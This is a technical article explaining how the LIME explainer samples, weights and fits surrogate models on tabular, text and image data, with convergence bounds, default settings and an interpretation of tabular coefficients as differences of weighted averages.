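# What LIME computes on tabular, text and image data: theoretical results

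## How LIME builds an explanation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in a paper for the 2016 KDD conference on data mining, and *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, also by them, presents it as a technique that works for any classifier. LIME treats the model as a function $f$ that takes an input and returns a real number, which for a classifier is usually the probability of one chosen class. It only feeds inputs to $f$ and records the outputs, so it needs no access to the inside of the model. A model handled this way is called a *black-box model*, whether its code is secret or too large for anyone to read.

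The user picks an input, the *instance* $\xi$, to find out why the model gave the output it did. LIME generates a few thousand *perturbed samples*, which are altered versions of the instance or new points, and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to samples that resemble the instance, then fits a linear model, the *surrogate model*, to the weighted outputs. LIME shows the user the surrogate's coefficients, called *interpretable coefficients*, as a bar chart or as coloured words or image patches.

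An example that ships with LIME's software shows how the coefficients are meant to be read. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees (500 here), was trained to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 92.4% of the test messages correctly. For one message, according to the documentation in uithub's copy of the software, the words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards atheism. Deleting both words should therefore lower the predicted probability of atheism from 0.57 to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The forest was right about this message partly because of these two words, which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Another header word, "Posting", appears in 21.6% of the training messages but only twice in the Christianity class.

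Under this interpretation, a coefficient is the change in the prediction when a word is removed. Whether this is correct depends on how LIME generates and weights its samples, which differs considerably between tabular, text and image data.

### The regression

The fitting step is common to all three kinds of data. Each perturbed sample $x_i$ comes with a vector $z_i$ of $d$ zeros and ones, its *interpretable features*. An entry $z_{ij}=1$ means that the sample keeps the $j$-th piece of the instance, and $z_{ij}=0$ means that it does not. The instance itself has a one in every place. LIME then solves

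$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta_0,\dots,\beta_d}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer on sample $i$, $\beta_0$ is the intercept and $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. The weight $\pi_i$ decides how much sample $i$ counts in the fit. The last term is the *ridge penalty*, which pulls the coefficients towards zero with a strength $\lambda$. (The theoretical papers write the penalty over the intercept as well. The software leaves the intercept out of it.)

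The weight falls with distance from the instance:

$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{-D(\mathbf 1,z_i)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector of the instance, $D$ is a distance between zero-one vectors, and $\nu$ is the *bandwidth*. A small $\nu$ makes the weights drop quickly, so that only close relatives of the instance matter. A very large $\nu$ makes every sample count the same.

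The regression uses $z_i$ as input and $f(x_i)$ as output. The model takes a real table row, text or image, while the surrogate gets only a record of which pieces were kept. Kernel SHAP, another popular explainer, solves nearly the same problem. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that it differs in using weights chosen to recover Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, and in not cutting features into intervals.

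LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same instance give somewhat different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg usually plot 100 runs for this reason. As $n$ grows, the runs agree more closely, and with no penalty the coefficients approach a fixed vector, the limit explanation $\beta^f$.

### Sampling a table row

Tabular data are rows of numbers with one column per feature. LIME first divides each feature's range into intervals called *bins*. The user supplies a training set, which need not be the data that trained the black-box model. By default, LIME cuts at the quartiles of this set, so each of the $p=4$ bins holds about a quarter of the training values. If a feature has many tied values, some quartiles coincide and the feature has fewer bins.

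The bins are there to make the explanation more informative. Garreau and von Luxburg explain that a user can then learn that feature 3 matters *because it lies between 1.5 and 7.8*, rather than just that it matters. In their example, a random forest predicts house prices around Boston, and a low share of lower-status residents in the neighbourhood has a positive influence on the predicted price.

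To make one perturbed sample, LIME goes through the features one by one. For feature $j$ it

1. draws one of the $p$ bins, each with probability $1/p$;
2. draws a value from a Gaussian truncated to that bin, with density proportional to $\exp(-(t-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2)$ inside the bin and zero outside it, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training values in the bin;
3. sets $z_{ij}=1$ if the bin is the one that contains $\xi_j$, and $z_{ij}=0$ otherwise.

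The draws in steps 1 and 2 take no account of $\xi$. People often picture LIME as scattering points around the instance, and the documentation has a drawing of just that, but the default tabular sampler scatters points over the whole range of the training data. The instance enters only afterwards, through $z$ and the weights. Take one bin from every feature and you get a box, or *cell*. With ten features there are $4^{10}$ cells, about a million, and each new sample is equally likely to land in any of them. So 5,000 samples will almost never include a second point from the instance's own cell. (The software puts the instance itself in as the first row.)

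LIME also draws each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg stress that the samples therefore don't preserve correlations between columns in the training set, even strong ones. If the columns were people's heights and weights, LIME would generate many tall people with the weight of a small child, and the model's predictions for them would count in the fit like any others.

All of this describes the *reference implementation*, the Python package `lime`, which LIME's creators maintain. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the R package localModel chooses its intervals afresh for each instance and iml uses no bins, so results about quartile bins do not carry over to them. For categorical columns, which need no binning, $z_{ij}=1$ means that the sample has the same category as the instance.

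### Sampling a text

For text, an interpretable feature is a distinct word of the document. With $d$ distinct words, LIME first draws a number $s$ uniformly from $1$ to $d$. It then picks $s$ of the words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that if "good" occurs ten times, picking it removes all ten occurrences. LIME then runs the model on the shortened text and records in $z_i$ which words remain.

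Because LIME draws $s$ first, the samples range evenly from nearly complete texts to empty ones. On average, one in $d$ samples is empty. A given word is kept with probability $(d-1)/(2d)$, slightly under one half.

Treating all repeats of a word as one feature suits a model that only counts words. For a model sensitive to word order, the package has another mode, off by default, that makes each occurrence its own feature and replaces it with a dummy word, "UNKWORDZ", instead of deleting it.

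### Sampling an image

LIME splits an image into *superpixels*, connected patches of similar pixels, and uses these as features because changing a single pixel rarely alters a prediction. By default, it finds the patches with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by both colour and position. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) uses about 100 superpixels per image.

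For each sample LIME tosses a fair coin for every superpixel. Heads, and the patch stays as it was; tails, and LIME paints it over with a replacement. If $\bar\xi$ is the replacement image, then a pixel $u$ in superpixel $j$ gets the value

$$x_{i,u}=z_{ij}\,\xi_u+(1-z_{ij})\,\bar\xi_u .$$

The user may choose one fixed colour for $\bar\xi$, such as black. Otherwise, LIME replaces each patch it switches off with that patch's mean colour, so a nearly uniform patch hardly changes. (A comment in the code describes this as the mean colour of the whole image, but the code computes a separate mean for each patch.)

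Because of the coin tosses, the number of superpixels turned off varies less between sampled images than the number of words removed varies between sampled texts. With 100 superpixels, between 40 and 60 are off in most samples, and an almost intact image practically never occurs.

### Distances, weights and default settings

The tabular version measures distance by the Euclidean distance between $\mathbf 1$ and $z_i$. Its square is just the number $s$ of zeros in $z_i$, so the weight is $\exp(-s/2\nu^2)$. The text and image versions use the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which comes to $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$. The weight is then

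$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{-\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

So in all three cases the weight depends only on how many features are off, not on which ones they are or how far a value has moved. In a table, a sample whose value lies just across a bin boundary counts as changed in that feature, the same as one at the far end of the range.

The settings below come from the LIME package's API reference and the code in uithub's copy of the repository. The repository was not changing quickly, since Ecosyste.ms' *Lime*, a catalogue entry last synchronised in May 2025, dates the latest push to 25 July 2024.

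| Default setting | Tabular | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples $n$, instance included | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| How LIME forms the features | quartile bins | distinct words | quickshift superpixels |
| Distance on $z$ | Euclidean | cosine, times 100 | cosine |
| Kernel width in the code | $0.75\sqrt d$ | 25 | 0.25 |
| Bandwidth $\nu$ in the formulas above | $0.75\sqrt d$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
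| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature selection | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Most features in the explanation | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |

The two numbers for text are the same bandwidth, because the code multiplies the cosine distance by 100 before computing the weight. A width of 25 in the code is therefore $\nu=0.25$ in the formula. Feature selection drops some features before the final fit. When more than six features are requested, the automatic setting runs a preliminary regression, keeps the features with the largest absolute coefficients, and fits again with only those. The limit of 100,000 for images is high enough to keep every superpixel. The theoretical analyses don't include feature selection.

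Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth for tabular data as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, but the software uses $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns. The API reference describes the default this way, and Snyk's *How to use lime*, a page of code examples, reproduces the line that sets it: `kernel_width = np.sqrt(training_data.shape[1]) * .75`. Garreau and von Luxburg seem to have put the 0.75 inside the root by mistake.

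The paper's bandwidth is only about 15% wider than the code's for any $d$. With ten features, for example, the paper's value is 2.74 and the code's is 2.37. A sample that differs from the instance in every bin has weight $e^{-1/1.125}\approx 0.41$ under the code's value and 0.51 under the paper's. The theorems hold for both values, since Garreau and von Luxburg prove them for any positive $\nu$, but getting numbers that match the software requires $\nu=0.75\sqrt d$.

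Samples far from the instance still carry substantial weight in tabular LIME, despite the "local" in the method's name. The average sample differs from the instance in three quarters of its features, and a sample at exactly that distance has weight 0.51, about half that of the instance itself. A sample that differs in every feature has weight 0.41. Cosine weights fall much lower for distant samples. A text that has lost half its words has weight 0.50, one that has lost three quarters has 0.14, and an empty one has 0.0003. None of these weights depends on $d$. It is hard to find a rationale for them, though, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose $\nu$.

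### Why theorists begin with models people can already read

People want LIME to explain models that are hard to understand, such as deep neural networks, but the mathematical work starts with simple models, such as linear models and small decision trees.

One reason is that when nobody understands a model, there is no known correct explanation to compare with LIME's. Garreau and Mardaoui show LIME applied to an image network that recognises a lion, with the top five patches highlighted. If one of those patches were sky, the network might really be using the sky, or LIME might be wrong, and the picture alone could not settle which. The newsgroup example avoided this problem because researchers could count header words in the training data. With a linear model, they can read the correct answer directly from the coefficients.

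The other reason is trust. Garreau and von Luxburg call a model simple if a human can already explain it to some degree. They ask why anyone would believe what a method reports about a deep convolutional network if it cannot explain how a linear model reached its prediction. They want some minimal proof that an explainer is correct. For example, it should recover the important coefficients of a linear model and give no weight to features the model never uses. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau say that if a model depends on the presence of one word, that word should get a high weight. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui use a shape detector, a function that returns 1 when every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise.

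If LIME fails on a linear model, that is a clear warning, because a harder model would not repair the fault. Success on a linear model is weaker evidence that LIME works on neural networks, which are arguably the models that matter. Theoretical results partly address this gap. The limit explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their limit explanations, so results proved for a single small model extend to models built by adding such models together. These include random forests but still leave out many networks.

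Even simple models can be a nontrivial test of LIME. Suppose a text model returns 0.9 when "good" is present and 0.2 when it is not. A surrogate with an intercept of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.7 on "good" matches it perfectly, and least squares without a penalty finds exactly these values, whatever the weights. The tabular model $f(x)=3x_1$ is harder to match because the surrogate's input is $z_1$, which is 1 in the instance's bin and 0 in the other three bins, some of which may lie below the instance's bin and some above it. The surrogate has only two levels with which to approximate a slope, so it is not obvious that its coefficient will be close to 3, or even positive.

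## Why the output settles on a fixed limit

The proof that LIME's coefficients approach a limit explanation $\beta^f$ is nearly the same for tables, texts and images. It starts from the standard formula for weighted least squares and also gives an expression for $\beta^f$ that people can calculate with.

### The least-squares solution

Take the regression without its penalty, so $\lambda=0$. Stack the zero-one vectors $z_i$ as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and put an extra 1 at the start of each row for the intercept. Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of the weights $\pi_i$, and let $y$ be the column of the model's answers $f(x_i)$. LIME then minimises $(y-Z\beta)^\top W(y-Z\beta)$. The gradient vanishes when $Z^\top WZ\beta=Z^\top Wy$, so

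$$\hat\beta=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}Z^\top Wy .$$

Now divide both factors by $n$. This doesn't change $\hat\beta$, because the two divisions cancel, but it turns each factor into an average over the samples:

$$\hat\Sigma_n=\tfrac1n Z^\top WZ,\qquad \hat\Gamma_n=\tfrac1n Z^\top Wy,\qquad \hat\beta=\hat\Sigma_n^{-1}\hat\Gamma_n .$$

The entries of $\hat\Sigma_n$ are averages of $\pi_i$, $\pi_iz_{ij}$ and $\pi_iz_{ij}z_{ik}$. Those of $\hat\Gamma_n$ are averages of $\pi_if(x_i)$ and $\pi_iz_{ij}f(x_i)$. LIME draws its samples independently from one distribution (except for the instance itself, which is one row among thousands), so by the law of large numbers each average approaches an expected value. Write $x$, $z$ and $\pi$ for a random sample, its interpretable features and its weight. The limits are

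$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbb E[\pi]&\mathbb E[\pi z_1]&\cdots&\mathbb E[\pi z_d]\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_1]&\mathbb E[\pi z_1]&\cdots&\mathbb E[\pi z_1z_d]\\ \vdots&\vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_d]&\mathbb E[\pi z_1z_d]&\cdots&\mathbb E[\pi z_d]\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma^f=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_1f(x)]\\ \vdots\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_df(x)]\end{pmatrix},$$

and the limit explanation is

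$$\beta^f=\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma^f .$$

For texts and images, $\Sigma$ depends only on the number of features $d$ and the bandwidth $\nu$; for tables, it also depends on the number of bins $p$. The black-box model therefore affects the limit only through the $d+1$ numbers in $\Gamma^f$. The first is the model's average weighted output. The others, one per feature, are the same average with the output counted as zero whenever the sample has lost that feature. Two models that agree on these numbers have the same limit explanation, even if they differ otherwise.

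The text model that depends only on whether "good" is present provides a simple check. It equals $0.2+0.7z_j$, where $j$ is the feature for "good", so its $\Gamma^f$ is 0.2 times the first column of $\Sigma$ plus 0.7 times the column for "good". Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ recovers the coefficients 0.2 and 0.7 exactly. The same is true of any model that is linear in $z$.

### Inverting Σ

For tabular data, the $(d+1)\times(d+1)$ matrix is easy enough to invert by hand, which gives a readable formula for $\beta^f$. Inverting it by computer, as one normally would, would give only a numerical value.

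The tabular weight $\exp(-s/2\nu^2)$, with $s$ the number of changed features, is a product of $d$ factors. Each feature contributes 1 if the sample is in the instance's bin and $e^{-1/2\nu^2}$ if it isn't. LIME also draws the bins independently, so the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. One feature's factor has mean

$$c=\frac1p+\Big(1-\frac1p\Big)e^{-1/2\nu^2},$$

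and so $\mathbb E[\pi]=c^d$. After weighting, a feature is in the instance's bin with probability $q=1/(pc)$, the *keep probability*, independently of the others. With ten features and default settings, $c$ is 0.936, $c^d$ is 0.517 and $q$ is 0.267, slightly above the 0.25 that holds without weights. In terms of $q$,

$$\Sigma=c^d\begin{pmatrix}1&q&\cdots&q\\ q&q&&q^2\\ \vdots&&\ddots&\\ q&q^2&&q\end{pmatrix}.$$

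We can solve $\Sigma\beta=\Gamma^f$ by subtracting $q$ times the first row from every other row. In those rows, the first entry and the off-diagonal entries $q^2$ become zero. Row $j$ keeps only its diagonal entry, now $q-q^2$, so one division gives the single unknown in that row. The tabular coefficient for feature $j$ therefore depends on only two expected values, $\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]$ and $\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]$.

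This shortcut fails for text. Because LIME draws the number of deletions first, the words of a sample are not independent. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, when the document is long and the bandwidth is very large, two given words both survive with probability close to 1/3, whereas the probability would be 1/4 if each word survived independently half the time. The cosine weight doesn't split into factors either. As a result, $\Sigma^{-1}$ has no zeros, and the coefficient of one word also involves $\mathbb E[\pi z_kf(x)]$ for every other word $k$.

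Symmetry still makes an exact formula possible. LIME treats all words alike, so $\Sigma$ has only three distinct entries, $\mathbb E[\pi]$, $\mathbb E[\pi z_1]$ and $\mathbb E[\pi z_1z_2]$, and its inverse has four distinct entries. For images, the matrices have the same pattern but different values. The coin tosses for superpixels are independent, and only the weights introduce dependence between them, so the cross terms shrink as the bandwidth grows, as Garreau and Mardaoui show.

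### From a limit to a theorem

The law of large numbers guarantees convergence but gives no rate. To get one, Garreau and von Luxburg bound the errors in the two averages separately. Every entry of $\hat\Gamma_n$ is an average of independent numbers between $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is a bound on $|f|$. Hoeffding's inequality makes a large error in such an average exponentially unlikely in $n$. A version of the inequality for matrices does the same for $\hat\Sigma_n$: the probability that $\|\hat\Sigma_n-\Sigma\|$ reaches $t$ is at most $4d\exp(-nt^2/32d^2)$. (The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.)

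It remains to see how these errors carry over to the coefficients. Once $\hat\Sigma_n$ is close enough to $\Sigma$,

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^f\|\le 2\|\Sigma^{-1}\|\,\|\hat\Gamma_n-\Gamma^f\|+2\|\Sigma^{-1}\|^2\,\|\Gamma^f\|\,\|\hat\Sigma_n-\Sigma\| .$$

If both averages are accurate, so are the coefficients, but $\Sigma^{-1}$ magnifies the errors. The second term contains the square of $\|\Sigma^{-1}\|$, and halving an error takes four times as many samples. The required $n$ therefore grows with the fourth power of $\|\Sigma^{-1}\|$.

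The resulting theorem for tabular data concerns a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\eta$. The distance between $\hat\beta$ and $\beta^f$ is less than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$ as soon as

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2^{15}M^2d^7p^8e^{2/\nu^2}}{c^{4d}\,\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

(The theorem has another lower limit on $n$, which is smaller unless $M$ is tiny.) Mardaoui and Garreau follow the same steps for text and obtain

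$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2^9\cdot70^4\,M^2d^9e^{10/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta},$$

again leaving out a smaller requirement.

The assumptions on the model are mild. Its output has to be bounded, as a class probability always is, but can have jumps, so decision trees are covered. For tabular data, the bound needs to hold only within the range of the training data. For text, it needs to hold on the unit sphere, because the analysis passes each text to the model as a vector of word weights scaled to length one.

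The assumptions about LIME matter more in practice. The results assume no ridge penalty and no feature selection, but the software uses both by default. For tables, the instance must also lie inside the training range in every column. A loan applicant with a higher income than anyone in the training set has no bin for that income, and Garreau and von Luxburg leave such cases to future work. They also assume that every column is continuous and has the full $p$ bins, although they say their analysis extends to varying numbers of bins.

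### How many samples the bounds require

For ten features, four bins, a model bounded by 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the tabular bound is $n\ge3.2\times10^{20}$ samples with the software's default bandwidth, or $1.5\times10^{20}$ with the slightly wider bandwidth in the paper. LIME uses 5,000 samples by default. At a million model queries per second, $3.2\times10^{20}$ samples would take about ten million years.

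The text bound is far larger. At the default $\nu=0.25$, the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$ is $e^{160}$, or about $3\times10^{69}$. For a review with 29 distinct words and the same tolerance and failure probability, the bound requires $n$ to be at least $5\times10^{95}$. There are only $2^{29}$ ways to keep or delete 29 words, about 537 million, so one could compute $\beta^f$ exactly by running the model on every possible shortened text instead of sampling.

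| | Tabular | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the bound with $d$, default bandwidth | $d^7$ | $d^9$ | $d^7$ |
| Exponential factor | $e^{2/\nu^2}$ | $e^{10/\nu^2}$ | $e^{4/\nu^2}$ |
| Its value at the default bandwidth | 1.4 (for $d=10$) | $3\times10^{69}$ | $6\times10^{27}$ |
| Samples per run in the main experiments | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Most of the excess for text comes from a crude estimate of $\|\Sigma^{-1}\|$. In several places the proof replaces every weight with the smallest possible weight, $e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}=e^{-8}$, the weight of an empty text. The estimate of $\|\Sigma^{-1}\|$ then contains a factor of $e^{40}$, which becomes $e^{160}$ when the estimate is raised to the fourth power. For the 29-word review, the estimate is about $2.6\times10^{21}$, while a direct calculation gives about 30.

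The tabular estimate is much better but still far too large. For the ten-feature example it is 956, while the true value is about 18. Even with the true value, the argument would give a required sample size of roughly $4\times10^{13}$, because the other inequalities also allow for the worst case at each step.

The theorems prove that the coefficients converge, but we can't use them to decide how many samples to take. The differences between their convergence rates don't mean much either. Garreau and Mardaoui think their somewhat better rate for images is an artefact of the proof, not a reason to sample less.

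Garreau and von Luxburg ran tabular LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples on linear models with 10 and 20 features, and the results matched the coefficients they had calculated from $\beta^f$. The results also matched for a Gaussian kernel, a smooth bump around one point. Garreau and Mardaoui ran image LIME on a shape detector applied to a handwritten digit, and the results agreed with the formula after only 1,000 samples. All of these runs kept the default penalty of 1, which the formula leaves out. The papers show the agreement in plots, and only for models simple enough for someone to work out $\beta^f$.

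For text, Mardaoui and Garreau also varied the number of samples and the number of distinct words. When they explained a small decision tree's output on a restaurant review, runs with 50 samples gave wildly different explanations, though they were surprised to find the predicted values still somewhat informative. At 8,000 samples, the runs clustered tightly around the predictions. The number of words mattered much less than the bound would suggest. Going from 29 to 52 distinct words multiplies $d^9$ by about 190, but the predictions for a linear model were no less accurate. They suspect that the true dependence on $d$ is weaker.

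The bound correctly predicts the direction of a small bandwidth's effect, since the text runs were more spread out at $\nu=0.05$ than at the default. At $\nu=0.05$, a text missing 30% of its words has a weight of 0.005, so most of the 5,000 samples contribute almost nothing to the fit.

A rough estimate from ordinary regression theory explains why 5,000 samples can be enough. For large $n$, the standard error of a tabular coefficient is about $\tau/\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$, where $\tau$ is the typical size of the surrogate's residuals. If $\tau$ is 1, the largest value possible for a model bounded by 1, the standard error is about 0.03 for ten features and 5,000 samples. The error of the whole coefficient vector is then typically about 0.1, the same tolerance for which the theorem requires $3.2\times10^{20}$ samples. The estimate is not a guarantee, but it is far closer to what the experiments show.

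### Explaining a sum piece by piece

The model appears in $\beta^f=\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma^f$ only through expected values of $f$ times something that doesn't depend on $f$. Expected values add, so for any two models $f$ and $g$ and any number $a$,

$$\beta^{f+g}=\beta^f+\beta^g,\qquad \beta^{af}=a\,\beta^f .$$

The limit explanation $\beta^f$ is linear in the model $f$ for tables, texts and images. A random forest for regression averages its trees, so its limit explanation is the average of theirs. A tree is a sum over its leaves, each of which contributes a constant on one region of the input space and zero elsewhere. A kernel model is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions. We can therefore compute the limit explanation for a single region or bump, then add the results with their weights.

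Garreau and von Luxburg tested this with two Gaussian kernels, and Mardaoui and Garreau with two random forests on text. In both cases, the explanation of the sum was the sum of the explanations, up to the noise from drawing new samples in each run. If LIME reused the same samples for $f$, $g$ and $f+g$, the equality would be exact for any $n$, since $\hat\beta$ is a fixed matrix times $y$. This also holds with a ridge penalty, but feature selection can break the equality because the selected features depend on the model's outputs.

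One consequence is that, for a classifier with two classes, the explanation of the second class is that of the first with every sign reversed. This is because the probability of the second class is $1-f$, and a constant model has no nonzero coefficients except the intercept. In the newsgroup example, "Host" had a weight of 0.14 towards atheism and therefore −0.14 towards Christianity, so the two charts contain the same information.

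The explanations add up only when the output that LIME explains is itself a sum. Many boosted-tree classifiers add up the outputs of their trees and then pass the total through a nonlinear function to get a probability. The explanations of the trees add up to LIME's explanation of the total, but not to its explanation of the probability. Neural networks apply nonlinear functions at every layer, so one can't split their explanations into a sum over their units.

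### Small changes to the model

Linearity also limits how much the explanation can move when the model changes slightly, for instance through rounding errors. The difference $\beta^f-\beta^g$ is the limit explanation of the function $f-g$. If that function is small everywhere, then so are all the entries of its $\Gamma$. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg derive

$$\|\beta^f-\beta^g\|\le\frac{\sqrt{d(9d+4p^2)}\;e^{1/2\nu^2}}{p-1}\,\|f-g\|_\infty ,$$

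where $\|f-g\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the two models anywhere in the training range. With ten features, four bins and the default bandwidth, the factor in front is about 14. If two models never differ by more than 0.01, their limit explanations are at most 0.14 apart, counting all coefficients and the intercept together. An intermediate step of the proof shows that no single coefficient other than the intercept moves by more than 0.03. The factor is modest, unlike those in the sample-size bounds, because $\Gamma^{f-g}$ contains the same small weights that make $\Sigma^{-1}$ large, and the two effects cancel.

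The same reasoning applies to text and images, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ is a fixed matrix for them too. For the 29-word review at the default bandwidth, multiplying $\|\Sigma^{-1}\|$ by the largest possible $\|\Gamma^{f-g}\|$ gives a factor of about 54.

For tables, the robustness bound requires the models to be close over the whole box that the training data span, including combinations of values that never occur together. Two models could agree on every real person and still have very different explanations if they disagree about tall adults who weigh as much as a small child. Retraining a model on the same data can easily produce such a pair. Someone could also deliberately build a model that behaves one way on real inputs and another on LIME's samples. Garreau and Mardaoui count vulnerability to adversarial attacks among LIME's well-known weaknesses, and the robustness bound does not protect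 against this kind.

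## Tabular data: what each coefficient measures and what the bandwidth changes

The main theorem of Garreau and von Luxburg gives a closed form for the tabular coefficient of feature $j$:

$$\beta_j^f=\frac{1}{c^{d}}\left(\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]-\frac{pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]\right).$$

Here $c$ is the mean of one feature's factor in the weight, as before. The intercept is

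$$\beta_0^f=\frac{1}{c^{d}}\left(\Big(1+\frac{d}{pc-1}\Big)\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]-\frac{pc}{pc-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]\right).$$

These formulas are exact for any bounded model, but it is hard to tell from them what a coefficient of, say, 0.2 means. A few lines of algebra clarify both its meaning and the role of the bandwidth.

### A difference of two averages

Garreau and von Luxburg take the first step in an appendix, where they pull out the common factor:

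$$\beta_j^f=\frac{1}{c^d}\cdot\frac{pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb E\big[\pi\,(pc\,z_j-1)\,f(x)\big].$$

Now replace $pc$ by $1/q$, where $q$ is the keep probability, and write $\mathbb E_\pi[g]=\mathbb E[\pi g]/c^d$ for the weighted average of any quantity $g$. (Dividing by $c^d=\mathbb E[\pi]$ makes the weights average to one.) The formula becomes

$$\beta_j^f=\frac{\mathbb E_\pi[z_jf(x)]-q\,\mathbb E_\pi[f(x)]}{q(1-q)} .$$

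Let $A_j$ be the weighted average of $f$ over samples that have feature $j$ in the instance's bin, and $B_j$ the weighted average over samples that don't. The first kind makes up a fraction $q$ of the total weight, so $\mathbb E_\pi[z_jf(x)]=qA_j$ and $\mathbb E_\pi[f(x)]=qA_j+(1-q)B_j$. Substituting both gives

$$\beta_j^f=\frac{qA_j-q^2A_j-q(1-q)B_j}{q(1-q)}=A_j-B_j .$$

The coefficient for feature $j$ is the average output when that feature is in the instance's bin, minus the average output when it is in a different bin.

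In both averages, every other feature is in its own bin with probability $q$, independently of the rest. Otherwise, it is equally likely to be in any of the other $p-1$ bins. Within a bin, values follow the same truncated Gaussian as before, because the weight depends only on which bins a sample matches.

Ordinary regression theory gives the same result. After weighting, the interpretable features are independent, so each coefficient in the joint fit equals the slope from regressing the output on that feature alone. Each feature is zero or one, so this slope is the difference between the two group means. Garreau and von Luxburg interpret the coefficient as a difference of two weighted averages for models that are constant on boxes, such as decision trees. The algebra above extends this interpretation to any bounded model.

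Suppose a model predicts crop yield from rainfall, temperature and fertiliser, and LIME explains its prediction for a field with rainfall in the top quartile. The rainfall coefficient is the average predicted yield when rainfall is in the top quartile minus the average when it is in the lower three, with LIME drawing temperature and fertiliser at random in both cases. The coefficient is in tonnes, not tonnes per millimetre of rain, and does not measure the effect of slightly less rain on this field.

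The effect of rainfall may depend on the other features. For a given feature $j$, let $S$ be the set of other features that are in the instance's bins, and let $\Delta_j(S)$ be the difference between the two averages when exactly those features match. Then

$$\beta_j^f=\sum_{S}q^{|S|}(1-q)^{d-1-|S|}\,\Delta_j(S).$$

With ten features there are $2^9=512$ such sets, so each coefficient is a weighted average of 512 effects. The bandwidth changes the weights but not the effects.

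### From the whole table to one cell

The keep probability is

$$q=\frac1{pc}=\frac{1}{1+(p-1)e^{-1/2\nu^2}} .$$

As $\nu$ grows, the exponential approaches 1 and $q$ falls to $1/p$, the probability that an unweighted sample lands in the instance's bin. The coefficient then compares two unweighted averages over LIME's samples, and it depends on the instance only through which bin of feature $j$ the instance falls in. In an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a very large bandwidth likewise means fitting a simple model to $f$ globally.

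As $\nu$ shrinks, the exponential goes to zero and $q$ rises to 1. All the other features are then in the instance's bins, so $A_j$ becomes the average of $f$ over the instance's cell. $B_j$ becomes the average over the $p-1$ cells that differ from it only in feature $j$. (Garreau and von Luxburg write that the coefficients go to zero in this limit, which contradicts their own formula for linear models. In practice they do vanish, but because of the software's ridge penalty.)

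The table below gives the keep probability for ten features and four bins at several bandwidths. The last column gives the weighted probability that the other nine features all match the instance, which is the case a local explanation should describe.

| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Keep probability $q$ | Average number of matching features, out of 10 | Probability that the other nine all match |
|---|---|---|---|
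| 0.37 | 0.93 | 9.3 | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.009% |
| 2.37 (software default) | 0.267 | 2.7 | 0.0007% |
| no weighting | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.0004% |

The default bandwidth is hardly different from no weighting. It gives $q = 0.267$, compared with 0.25 without weighting and 0.263 with the slightly wider bandwidth that Garreau and von Luxburg give. The number of matches among the other nine features has a binomial distribution, and changing $q$ from 0.267 to 0.25 moves only about 5% of its mass. If the model outputs a probability, each $\Delta_j(S)$ lies between −1 and 1, so no coefficient can change by more than about 0.1, and most would change by far less.

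Without weighting, a sample usually matches the instance in one to four features, and each additional match raises its weight by only 9%. A sample that differs from the instance in every feature has less than half the weight of the instance, but few samples come close to matching in none of the features or in all of them.

The default bandwidth, $0.75\sqrt d$, also makes the comparison more global as the number of features grows. The keep probability $q$ is 0.34 for two features but 0.253 for fifty. Using more bins doesn't make the comparison more local either. The LIME API reference offers deciles as an alternative to quartiles, which narrows the instance's bin. But with ten features and the default bandwidth, deciles give a keep probability of 0.108, so a typical sample matches the instance in about one feature instead of nearly three.

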